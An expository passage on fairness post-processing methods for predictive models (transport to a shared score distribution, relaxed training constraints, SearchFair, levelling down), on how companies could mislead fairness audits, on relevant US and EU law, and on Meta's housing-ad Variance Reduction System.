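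Lafargue and colleagues describe transport to the barycentre as proven optimal for accuracy, but the proofs hold only under several conditions. The company must know each person's group when it makes the prediction, measure accuracy by squared error, and start from the best possible predictor, which no company has. The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no decisions. Le Gouic and colleagues point out that the best predictor of a yes-or-no outcome is a probability, so their formula compares a fair classifier with a predictor that outputs probabilities. They suggest using the result on scores before applying a cut-off.

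The proofs also assume that scores have a density, which rules out ties. Suppose 40 members of B all score exactly 0.45 and fill the ranks from 60% to 70%. The barycentre's scores over those ranks run from about 0.54 to 0.58, and the old scores don't determine who gets which. Chzhen and colleagues break ties randomly by adding a tiny random number to every score, for example between −0.00001 and 0.00001. Le Gouic and colleagues also randomise when scores are tied. Jiang and colleagues sort each group into 100 bins by rank and give everyone in a bin the same new score, so in the example about six members of A or four members of B would share each score.

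As Chzhen and colleagues put it, candidates with the same salary rank within their groups should receive the same salary. This is appealing if employers have underpaid one group for equal work, since rank is then more informative about a person than pay. It is harder to defend if the groups differ in something that matters for the job. Even if all the conditions hold, we can't tell from the theorem which of these is the case.

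### How well it works on data

The procedure needs weaker assumptions to reach parity than to stay accurate. Chzhen and colleagues prove that it brings any starting model close to parity using people's features and groups, without their true labels. They also prove that the largest gap between two groups' selection rates at any cut-off has an expected value of at most 6 / √(N + 1), where N is the number of people in the smaller group's sample. With 400 people the bound is 0.30, which is larger than the gap the company in the example started with. With 10,000 it is 0.06.

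In experiments, the gaps were much smaller than the bound. One dataset covers 1,994 American communities, which Chzhen and colleagues split into two groups by the size of their black population. The largest gap for a standard model predicting crime rates was 0.45. Post-processing reduced it to 0.08 but raised the mean squared error from 0.020 to 0.033.

Jiang and colleagues tested their version on census data, predicting who earns more than $50,000 for four groups defined by race and sex. They added up the differences between each group's selection rate and the overall rate at a cut-off of 0.50. Transport reduced this total from 0.413 to 0.013 but raised the error rate from 14.2% to 17.4%. They also measured the differences between groups across all cut-offs, and transport reduced that total from 0.806 to 0.042. A version of Hardt and colleagues' method, which shifts all of a group's scores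 by a constant, increased it to 1.058.

Transport worked less well on the communities data, which Jiang and colleagues divided into eight groups. The error rate rose from 11.6% to 32.1%, and the total difference at the 0.50 cut-off fell only from 0.581 to 0.226. A company that applies the method to an audit set has an easier task, because it can compute the ranks on the same people the auditor will count.

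### Moving only part of the way

A company can also stop before the distributions match. Jiang and colleagues show that the partial change that alters predictions least moves each group along a shortest path towards the barycentre. When change is measured by plain distance, there are many such paths. The company can move everyone in B part of the way, or move some of them all the way and leave the rest alone. With yes-or-no decisions, only the second option is possible. Going halfway then means reversing 40 of the 80 rejections, which brings the disparate impact ratio to exactly 0.80.

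With squared distance, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, prove that the best partial solution is a weighted average of the original prediction and the fully fair one. They measure unfairness by the groups' average squared distance from their barycentre. To reduce it to a share α of its original level, the company computes

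new score = √α · original score + (1 − √α) · fair score

Reducing the unfairness to a fraction α of its original value adds (1 − √α)² times the extra error that full parity would add. Halving the unfairness therefore adds only about 8.5% as much error as removing it. But halving is a smaller change than it sounds, because the measure uses squared distances. In the example, the gap between the two medians would shrink only from 0.10 to 0.07.

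Moving the groups halfway to the shared distribution (α = 1/4) cuts the gap between their medians to 0.05 at a quarter of the full transport cost. If scores are again spread evenly between the known values, the selection rates at the 0.50 cut-off become roughly 0.48 for A and 0.39 for B, a ratio of about 0.81. The company would pass the four-fifths test while the two groups' scores remained visibly different. To pass while keeping the total at 420 offers, it could reverse 27 decisions in each group, or 54 in all, compared with 40 if it only raised B's selection rate.

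## Relaxed constraints: fitting a fairer set of answers

Group-specific cut-offs and label transport both require the company to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision. A company can avoid this by building the fairness condition into training. The training algorithm then uses group membership to choose the model's weights, but the finished model uses only the other features. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) presents a method of this kind, designed partly because many countries prohibit both decisions based on sex or race and decisions that affect the groups unequally.

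Training algorithms can't easily work with the demographic parity gap, so researchers replace it with a smoother condition, called a relaxed constraint. A model can satisfy this condition and still select the two groups at very different rates.

### Why the exact gap is hard to optimise

Let f(x) be the amount by which a person's score exceeds the cut-off. For the 1,000 applicants, this is the score minus 0.50, and the company selects everyone with f(x) > 0. With n_A people in group A and n_B in group B, the gap is

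DP(f) = (1/n_A) · Σ_{i in A} 1[f(xᵢ) > 0] − (1/n_B) · Σ_{i in B} 1[f(xᵢ) > 0]

The expression 1[f(xᵢ) > 0] equals 1 if the company selects person i and 0 if it doesn't.

Most training algorithms improve a model in many small steps, each time making the slight change in the weights that would help most. But a slight change usually moves everyone's score a little without changing any decision, so the gap stays the same. When a member of B crosses the cut-off, the gap jumps by 1/400, or 0.0025. Between jumps, nothing indicates which way to change the weights. Zafar and colleagues point out that the disparate impact ratio has the same flat stretches. It is also non-convex, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

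Group-specific cut-offs avoid the difficulty because the company has only two numbers to choose. A model with hundreds of weights has far too many combinations to try.

### From decisions to average scores

The linear relaxation replaces each yes-or-no decision with the score behind it:

LR(f) = (1/n_A) · Σ_{i in A} f(xᵢ) − (1/n_B) · Σ_{i in B} f(xᵢ)

This is the difference between the groups' average scores, and it changes smoothly as the weights change. Zafar and colleagues express the same idea as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let sᵢ be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, and let s̄ be A's share of all n people. Then

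Cov(s, f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) · f(xᵢ)

The two formulas differ only by a constant factor, as Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) show in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*:

Cov(s, f) = (n_A · n_B / n²) · LR(f)

With 600 people in A and 400 in B, the factor is 0.24. If A's average score is 0.10 higher than B's, the covariance is 0.024.

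The company then chooses a tolerance c and trains the model by solving

minimise L(f) subject to −c ≤ Cov(s, f) ≤ c

where L(f) measures the model's errors on the training data. If the score is a weighted sum of a person's features, the problem is convex for the usual error measures, and standard software can find the best solution.

In tests on census and bank marketing data, Zafar and colleagues found that a smaller covariance went with a higher disparate impact ratio. They acknowledged that they had only observed this relation and could not derive it, because it depends on the model and the data.

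### Equal averages, unequal selection rates

A small example shows how the relation can fail. Suppose four people in each group have these scores:

| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.15 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.95, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.45 |

The averages are equal, so the covariance is zero and the model satisfies the relaxed constraint. But at a cut-off of 0.50, the company selects three people from A and one from B, a gap in selection rates of 0.50 and a ratio of 0.33. One candidate's very high score raises B's average but doesn't help the other three get selected.

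Moving the cut-off changes the gap but not the covariance. At 0.25 the company selects three people from each group, and the gap disappears. At 0.60 it selects only the top candidate from B, and the gap becomes −0.25. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove this in general in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. Adding the same amount to everyone's score raises both averages equally, so the linear relaxation does not restrict where the cut-off lies.

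The relaxation is exact if the company decides by lottery, so that a person who scored 0.55 has a 55% chance of an offer. A group's expected selection rate is then its average score, which is 0.45 for both groups here. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that parity of scores is equivalent to demographic parity under such a lottery, but is only a relaxation of it when a cut-off determines the decisions.

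Lohaus and colleagues also argue that the constraint has little effect on flexible models. Such a model can equalise the averages by giving a few people extreme scores, like the 0.95 in the example, while leaving nearly all its decisions unchanged. Because this barely reduces accuracy, training tends to produce this solution.

### Searching for a gap of zero

Their remedy, SearchFair, still uses a relaxation during training, but relies on the actual gap to decide how much weight to give it. The company solves

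minimise L(f) + λ · R(f) + β · Ω(f)

Here R(f) is a convex stand-in for the gap, Ω(f) penalises complicated models, and λ and β set their weights. With λ = 0 the model favours group A, as before. With λ = 1 it usually favours group B. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously as λ increases, so it must be zero for some λ in between.

To find that point, the company trains a model with λ = 0.5 and calculates the gap from the model's decisions. If the model still favours A, the company tries 0.75 next. If it favours B, the company tries 0.25. Lohaus and colleagues repeated this halving ten times in the experiments. The proof applies to the whole population, but the search uses a sample, so the result is fair only up to sampling error.

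They compared SearchFair with Zafar and colleagues' constraint and several other methods on six datasets, using simple linear models and more flexible ones. They set the tolerance of the relaxed constraint to zero and measured all results on people the models had not seen in training. These are averages over ten runs:

| Data and model | Gap, no constraint | Gap, relaxed constraint | Difference in average scores, relaxed constraint | Gap, SearchFair |
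|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Adult, linear | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adult, flexible | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Communities, linear | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Communities, flexible | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The CelebA models use labels such as "black hair" to predict whether a celebrity is smiling in a photograph, and the groups are men and women. The relaxed constraint nearly equalised the groups' average scores but reduced the gap by only 0.04. SearchFair reduced the gap to 0.02, although the two groups' average scores still differed by 0.42. A model can therefore violate the relaxed condition badly while nearly meeting the real one.

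The Adult models predict high incomes from census data. Here the relaxed constraint worked with the linear model and did almost nothing with the flexible one, as expected from the argument about extreme scores. The linear models' perfect fairness results are less impressive because their error rate was 24%, the same as that of a model that gives everyone the same answer, which is always perfectly fair by this metric. SearchFair's flexible model also had an error rate of 24%. On the communities data, its flexible model was wrong 32% of the time, compared with 34% for a constant answer. The CelebA results support the method better, because SearchFair's error rate there was 19%, compared with 16% without any constraint and 48% for a constant answer.

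The comparison also depends on how the researchers tuned the models. In the main experiments, they chose the settings that gave the best accuracy. When they also considered the gap, the relaxed constraint did much better on most datasets, though it still failed with the linear model on CelebA.

Later work has looked for stand-ins that stay closer to real decisions. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) found that the mismatch tends to be larger when the stand-in is unbounded, as the linear one is. Khatti and colleagues use S-shaped curves that stay between 0 and 1. If the curve puts every person within γ of 0 or 1, and the relaxed gap is at most ε, the real gap is at most ε + γ. With both at 0.05, it can't exceed 0.10. In their experiments, an ordinary S-curve fell well short of the target disparate impact ratio, but a version 50 times steeper matched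 it closely. The drawback of these curves is that the training problem is no longer convex.

### A training method used as post-processing

Researchers usually classify relaxed constraints as a training method rather than post-processing, because the method trains a new model on features and true labels. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues adapt the linear relaxation to alter audit answers, and use it alongside the threshold, reject option and transport methods.

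The company can train a new model under a fairness constraint to predict its existing model's answers instead of the true labels. The new model reproduces those answers, including the mistakes, as closely as the constraint allows. The existing model is unchanged and can go on serving users. As with other post-processing, only some of the new model's decisions differ from the existing model's.

Let h_p be the existing model, S the audit set and τ the largest gap the company is willing to show. If we count changed answers and limit the gap in both directions, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' problem is to choose a model h that will

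minimise the number of people x in S with h(x) ≠ h_p(x)

subject to |DP(h, S)| ≤ τ

where DP(h, S) is the gap in h's answers on the audit set. They observe that methods for repairing an unfair model solve the same problem, except that they use the training data in place of S. A company that wants to deceive an auditor can therefore use whatever repair method works best.

If the company can set each answer separately, it doesn't need to train anything. Changing one answer in a group of n people moves the gap by 1/n, so each change has more effect in the smaller group. Halving the gap among the 1,000 applicants takes 40 changes in B but 60 in A. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives an example in which two changed answers hide a disparity of 0.01 in an audit set of 400 people split equally between two groups.

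Fitting a model takes more work, but it gives the company a rule it can apply to further queries. If the model uses only features, it also gives the same answer to any two people with identical features. This consistency can require more changes. Suppose the company lowers the cut-off to 0.45 for everyone. It then selects the 40 members of B, but if A's scores are spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.50, it also selects about 38 more members of A. After these 78 changes, the gap is still about 0.16. To do better without using group membership, the new model has to give more weight to features that are more common among the rejected members of B than among those of A.

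### Fairness on one finite set

The constraint in this problem applies only to the people in S. In the audit of 100 applicants, the company could pass by changing four answers in B. If it also gives those four people real offers but changes nothing else, B's selection rate in the full pool rises from 120 to 124 out of 400, and the ratio there is 0.62.

A fitted model can have a milder form of the same problem. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the fairness generalisation error as the expected fairness gap on new people minus the gap on the training data. They measured it on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Ordinary training and three methods that penalise unfairness all produced a noticeable error, especially with little data. Some of the fairness methods increased the error, sometimes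 doubling it.

Laakom and colleagues also prove an upper limit on this error. The limit rises with the amount of information the model retains about the particular people it learned from, and with the quantity

1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)

For an audit set with 60 people from A and 40 from B, this quantity is about 0.040. With 90 and 10 it is 0.094, because only 10 people then determine B's selection rate. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) likewise concludes that fairness carries over reliably only if the model adapts to its sample to a limited extent and neither group is extremely small.

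When these conditions hold, fairness on the chosen set can carry over to other people. Khatti and colleagues trained on 26,048 people from the Adult data and found similar gaps among the people they had held back. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading explanation models, the original form of fairwashing, remained usable for people outside the group they were fitted to. A company could therefore also use them to justify later unfair decisions. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' formulation also covers this kind of deception.

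A company that applies the new model to its users needs the model to be fair on people it wasn't fitted to. If the company uses the model only to answer a single batch of audit queries, the model only has to be fair on that batch, because that is where the auditor computes the gap. If the auditor then sends a second set of people, the company can keep the same model and risk failing, or fit another one and risk giving two different answers for anyone who appears in both sets.

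## When post-processing is a real remedy and when only the audit answers change

Each of these methods works the same way in a company's live system as on the answers it sends to an auditor, so we can't tell from the method whether the company is repairing its model or disguising it. A company reports a post-processed model honestly if its users receive the same decisions that the auditor sees.

### Three uses of one adjustment

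Suppose the company with 1,000 applicants lowers group B's cut-off to 0.45, which adds 40 offers and raises the disparate impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.80. It could do this for every applicant, only in the auditor's copy, or for every applicant until it has its certificate. If later applicants have similar scores, the results are:

| Where the lower cut-off applies | Ratio the auditor sees | Ratio among users during the audit | Ratio among users afterwards |
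|---|---|---|---|
| Every applicant, permanently | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The auditor's copy only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Every applicant, until the certificate arrives | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The company in the first row is honest and the one in the second is not. The third company gave the auditor only true answers, and 40 people actually got offers. But anyone who reads the certificate a month later will be misled, so the criterion has to hold for as long as the company relies on the certificate. A ratio can also fall because the company retrained its model or attracted different applicants. A later discrepancy therefore shows that the certificate is out of date, but not that the company planned the change.

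The criterion applies to each person's decision, because two sets of decisions can have the same ratio and favour different people. If the company randomises its decisions, rerunning the process may give a person a different outcome, so the auditor needs either the outcome each person actually received or the true odds.

Meeting the criterion doesn't make a model fair. A company that openly reports a ratio of 0.60 is honest too.

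### What happens when a company deploys the adjustment

The main argument for deploying post-processing is that it changes what happens to people, in this case 40 applicants who would otherwise be rejected. It is also often the only option, because a company that buys its model from a vendor may see only the predictions and be unable to control when the vendor retrains.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested how well this works by applying Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, an open-source version of the threshold method, in eight evaluations from fields including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Two evaluations used the same law school data, so there were seven independent sources. Each evaluation had two or three models, for a total of 21 cases. Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest group rates of positive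 predictions, before and after setting the cut-offs for demographic parity.

The gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2. In one law school model, it fell from 0.351 to 0.030. But it widened in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 0.05, including a farm lending model where it rose from 0.009 to 0.031.

The five failures among the large gaps seem to be mostly measurement problems. Four came from data with very small groups. One test set contained a single Native American defendant, so one prediction determined whether that group's rate was 0 or 1. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the gap narrowed in all four cases. In the fifth, the model had practically memorised the students it was trained on, and cut-offs chosen on those students worked badly on new ones. With cut-offs chosen on students the model had not seen, the gap fell from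 0.235 to 0.007.

These results support using the method when a model has a large disparity, provided the company checks the outcome on new people and on groups of reasonable size. The evidence about small disparities is much more limited, since it comes from four cases in two lending datasets.

### Levelling down

A company can also reach parity by treating the better-off group worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They object to it when one group's loss does not help the other.

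The main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. A hospital can reclassify some black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes of this kind would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk. The system then misses more cancers in white patients and catches no more in black patients, but it scores better on equal opportunity.

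Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why standard methods tend to move both groups' rates towards each other instead of raising only one group's. A group metric requires two rates to match but doesn't specify the level, and engineers then pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain some of these. Adjusting both groups therefore loses less accuracy than raising one group all the way.

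The reject option method did this to the 1,000 applicants when it gave B 40 more offers and took 30 from A. If the company has enough vacancies, it could make the same 40 offers to B without taking any from A. Rejecting the 30 applicants from A would then serve only to raise the ratio from 0.80 to 0.89. In the most extreme case, the company lowers A's selection rate to match B's, which raises the ratio to 1 but leaves nobody in B better off.

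The objection is weaker when places are scarce. If the company has exactly 420 vacancies, it can't hire 48 more people from B without hiring 48 fewer from A. The question is then whether that redistribution is justified.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested how common levelling down is by running sample code from two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data. In both, the disadvantaged group's results improved and the advantaged group's got worse. The tests don't show that every such loss was avoidable.

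In Narla's study, a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American lender, predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Post-processing made the two rates almost equal, but it also raised the rate of predicted default in every income quarter from less than 4% to about 40%, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would turn away far more people at every income level. The fairness constraint may not be the only cause, because the tool also replaced the ordinary cut-off with one chosen for a different measure of accuracy. Narla did not test the two changes separately.

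Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the company must select at least 40% of each group, it can keep A's 300 offers and raise B's from 120 to 160. This may reduce accuracy more, because the company has to change predictions the model is more confident about. Levelling down is easy to spot if the company reports each group's rate before and after the adjustment, but many fairness reports give only the difference between the groups.

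### When the adjusted prediction decides nothing

Post-processing can also change predictions without changing what happens to anyone. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) found this in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, a study of how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) might choose whose tax returns to examine. They trained a model to predict who had understated their tax by more than $200, using about 71,900 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had picked at random and checked line by line. They then simulated tax audits of the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest scores, matching the average audit rate in those years. The model's selections were concentrated among people with low and middle incomes and left out the top fifth of earners, even though misreporting becomes more common as income rises.

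Black and colleagues then used Hardt and colleagues' method to set separate cut-offs for ten income groups. In the simulation, the demographic parity and equal opportunity versions selected the same share of each income group as the original model. Among people who had misreported, all three selected 5.6% of those in the group whose incomes start at about $26,000 and none in the top group. The appendix is inconsistent about the equalised odds version. Its text describes a shift towards low incomes, but its tables show every selected taxpayer in the top income group.

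The cut-offs made so little difference because they affect people near the middle of the ranking, while the IRS can examine only those at the very top. The simulation's design also contributed, because the software returned only a yes or no, so Black and colleagues ranked the people with a "yes" by their original scores. Label transport might have worked better, since it is designed to produce equal selection rates at any cut-off.

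The same thing can happen in hiring. If the company interviews everyone above the cut-off but hires only the ten highest scorers, lowering B's cut-off adds 40 interviews and no jobs. A ratio of 0.80 for interviews would be true, but an auditor would be wrong to take it for the hiring ratio. The honesty criterion therefore has to be defined for a specific decision.

The tax study also supports the more general objection that post-processing leaves the cause of a disparity in place. Part of the problem was that the model predicted whether people had misreported but not by how much, and adjusting its cut-offs could not have supplied that information. When Black and colleagues trained a model to predict the amount instead, it shifted audits toward high earners and raised the simulated revenue from $3.05 billion to $10.22 billion. However, the share of audits that found nothing significant also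 rose, from 3.5% to 23.3%.

Finding the cause takes time, and the 40 applicants need an answer now. The company therefore has a good reason to deploy a post-processing adjustment while it investigates, but not to stop investigating once the ratio reaches 0.80.

### Separate cut-offs and the law

With separate cut-offs, two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. One defence is that equal scores may not mean equal ability. If a model underrates members of B, a score of 0.45 in B might represent the same chance of success as 0.50 in A. The company needs evidence for this, but in the running example the members of B just below the cut-off would do worse than their scores predict.

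This defence would probably not be enough for American employers anyway. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service converted applicants' aptitude test results into percentiles within their own racial group before referring them to employers, which is the same idea as label transport. Congress banned the practice in section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

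If a hiring model's score counts as such a test, the ban covers group-specific cut-offs directly, and its wording seems to cover the reject option method and label transport too. An employer can still lower the cut-off for everyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. That reasoning is more favorable to relaxed constraints, which use group membership in training and not in each decision, but it does not settle whether they are lawful.

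Under the ban, an honest employer may therefore face a disparate impact claim if it leaves the ratio at 0.60, or a claim of intentional discrimination if it repairs the ratio with separate cut-offs. Audit-only post-processing does not remove this legal risk, because the original disparity remains and the employer has also misled its auditor.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex. Outside mortgage lending, they generally may not ask about an applicant's race.

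European law regulates the use of sensitive data separately from the way a company treats people. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems when they strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit a one-off repair better than separate cut-offs, which require knowing every new applicant's group. The 2026 amendments widened the exception.

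Permission to process the data does not make it lawful to favour one group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let an individual man's circumstances override the preference. Both cases concerned appointments made by people, but by analogy, a fixed lower cut-off for one group looks closer to the rule the court rejected, because it leaves no room for individual assessment.

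### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's adjustment to its housing advertisement delivery system reached real users and still caused a dispute. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing advertising discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled and agreed to pay the maximum legal penalty of $115,054 (Reuters, 2022). It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

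When someone opens Facebook, an automatic auction decides which advertisements they see. The result depends partly on Meta's models, which predict how likely that person is to respond to each advertisement. Meta (2023) describes a new system that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement so far with the people the advertiser wanted to reach, then adjusts the advertisement's value in later auctions to make the two groups more alike. This is much like post-processing, since it changes the outcome without retraining the prediction models. The system receives no individual's sex or race, only totals with random noise added, and Meta estimates the racial totals from surnames and postcodes.

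The settlement measures success by a quantity called variance:

variance = ½ · Σ_g |eligible share of g − delivered share of g|

The delivered share is group g's share of the advertisement's impressions, which are the times it appeared on a screen. The eligible share is g's share of all advertising impressions that the target audience received on Meta in the previous 30 days. If the eligible shares are 50% men and 50% women and the delivered shares are 40% men and 60% women, the variance is 10%. To remove this variance, Meta would have to move a tenth of the advertisement's impressions from women to men.

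The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81.0% of them. An outside firm, Guidehouse, would check the results, under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's engineers defend using the target audience as the baseline because it doesn't depend on Meta's ranking algorithm and because Meta already limits how housing advertisers can choose it. They argue that the goal resembles equal opportunity if everyone in that audience counts as qualified to see the ad, and demographic parity if not.

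*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that Meta could meet these targets without giving more people access to housing advertisements. Variance is calculated from impressions, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. Variance would also fall if Meta showed the advertisement less often to the favoured group and no more often to the other.

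The targets also give a small advertisement the same weight as a large one. Imana and colleagues illustrated this with a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, of which Meta could leave out 19% under the race target. If Meta left out the largest ones, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with 19% if it chose at random. This calculation shows what the settlement permits and is not evidence that Meta exempted large advertisers.

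The baseline is open to criticism too. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide based on the same evaluation, recommends goals that don't depend on the platform's past ad delivery. Suppose a target audience is half men and half women, but the men received 60% of all ad impressions last month. Meta would then achieve zero variance by giving men 60% of the housing ad impressions.

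Imana and colleagues also tested the system by buying advertisements. They ran 36 pairs with a budget of $20 each, labelling one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The system made less difference for sex, since the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs. But across all the pairs, it reduced the average number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.0%. Levelling down occurred in four of six pairs advertising a hair product, where both groups saw less of the advertisement with the system on.

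The experiment has some weaknesses. The advertisements were for products such as golf and insurance, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing advertisements, which would have left no untreated version to compare. Imana and colleagues also had to estimate the eligible shares from the average results of the treated advertisements, which makes those advertisements look closer to the target. The difference between the paired advertisements is better evidence than the exact variance.

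The experiment supports Meta on the honesty criterion. Guidehouse calculates compliance from totals that Meta supplies and, according to Imana and colleagues, cannot inspect the company's internal data. But the test advertisements went to ordinary users, and their delivery changed in the direction Meta had promised. The disagreement is about whether balanced impressions are worth having if fewer people see the advertisement.

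Meta also said it would extend the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again, labeled as a job ad and as a credit ad. Black users made up 55–60% of its audience, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% with no label. This was a small test of one ad on three audiences, but it suggests that the result for housing doesn't extend to jobs and credit.

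## Whether the altered data contain new individuals

When a company marks 40 rejected members of group B as selected in the auditor's copy, everyone in the file is still a real applicant. Lafargue and colleagues write that post-processing methods "modify the attributes of the individuals", which is right only if a model's decision counts as an attribute of a person. Whether the altered data contain new individuals depends on which of three changes we mean. An invented person has features that nobody in the source data (the company's full, unaltered records) has. A reversed decision pairs a real person with a decision the model did not give them. A changed count means a real person appears more or less often than in the source.

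### Four records and four ways to change them

Suppose the source data contain only four applicants, and the model selects everyone with at least five years of experience.

| Record | Age | Years of experience | Group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | A | selected |
| 2 | 31 | 8 | A | selected |
| 3 | 38 | 12 | B | selected |
| 4 | 29 | 4 | B | rejected |

The selection rates are 1 for A and 0.50 for B, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.50. The company can raise it to 1 by changing record 4 in any of these ways:

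| Change | What the file now has in place of record 4 |
|---|---|
| Reversed decision | age 29, 4 years, B, selected |
| Invented person, any number allowed | age 29, 5.002 years, B, selected |
| Invented person, existing values only | age 29, 8 years, B, selected |
| Changed count | age 38, 12 years, B, selected (a second copy of record 3) |

With the reversed decision, the features and group still describe the real applicant, but the model rejects anyone with four years of experience.

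To invent a person, the company changes a record's features until the model selects it. An auditor who runs the model on the altered file will therefore get the decisions the company reported. Lafargue and colleagues point out that a method which adjusts features freely can produce impossible values, such as an age of 1.002 or −1. The 5.002 in the table is one such value if the company records experience in whole years. Lafargue and colleagues also tried a variant that replaces each altered value with the nearest one already in its column. If the company uses only values already in the column, the smallest increase in experience that gets record 4 selected is to eight years. Every value in the new record then occurs in the source data, but nobody there is 29 with eight years of experience.

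After the count is changed, all four rows still describe real applicants and show the model's decisions for them, but one applicant appears twice and another is missing. Lafargue and colleagues call this kind of change "only a different sampling of the original individuals".

The company could also alter the group column. If it lists record 2 under B, the selection rates become 1 out of 1 for A and 2 out of 3 for B, a ratio of 0.67. As with a reversed decision, the features belong to a real person but one of the other entries is false.

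### How the methods differ

Group-specific cut-offs, the reject option method, label transport and relaxed constraints can all reverse decisions, but none of them adds people or changes how often each person appears. Label transport may give someone a score that nobody had before, but the person is the same. A relaxed constraint produces a new model, but its predictions are for the same people. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues adapt these methods to a query audit, the company cannot change who appears or how often, because the auditor has already chosen both.

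The other kinds of change come mainly from pre-processing, which alters the training data. One such method, relabelling, changes past outcomes in the same way that post-processing changes a model's decisions. Kamiran and Calders proposed it in *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), which aims for the "least intrusive modifications" that remove the bias from a dataset.

They explain the method with ten job applicants in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011). Employers hired four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 0.40. To close it without changing the total number hired, the company has to relabel M men and M women, where

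M = gap · n_A · n_B / n

With five people in each group, M is 0.40 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The company trains a model to rank the applicants by their chance of being hired. It then relabels the highest-ranked rejected woman, whose chance was 40%, as hired, and the lowest-ranked hired man, whose chance was 69%, as rejected. Both groups now have a hiring rate of 3 out of 5. For the 1,000 applicants, the formula gives 0.20 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 48, the same number of offers that one group gained and the other lost under the cut-offs that kept the total fixed.

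Kamiran and Calders also describe two ways to remove the gap without changing any labels. The first, reweighting, gives each record a weight equal to the share of records that would have its combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so 30% would be hired women if hiring were unrelated to sex, but only 20% are. Each hired woman gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, hired men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. After weighting, each sex has the equivalent of three hired and two rejected applicants.

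For training algorithms that can't use weights, resampling reaches the same totals by copying and dropping rows. It duplicates one hired woman and the rejected man, and drops one rejected woman and one hired man. If the company picks the people nearest the cut-off, it drops the same two people it would have relabelled.

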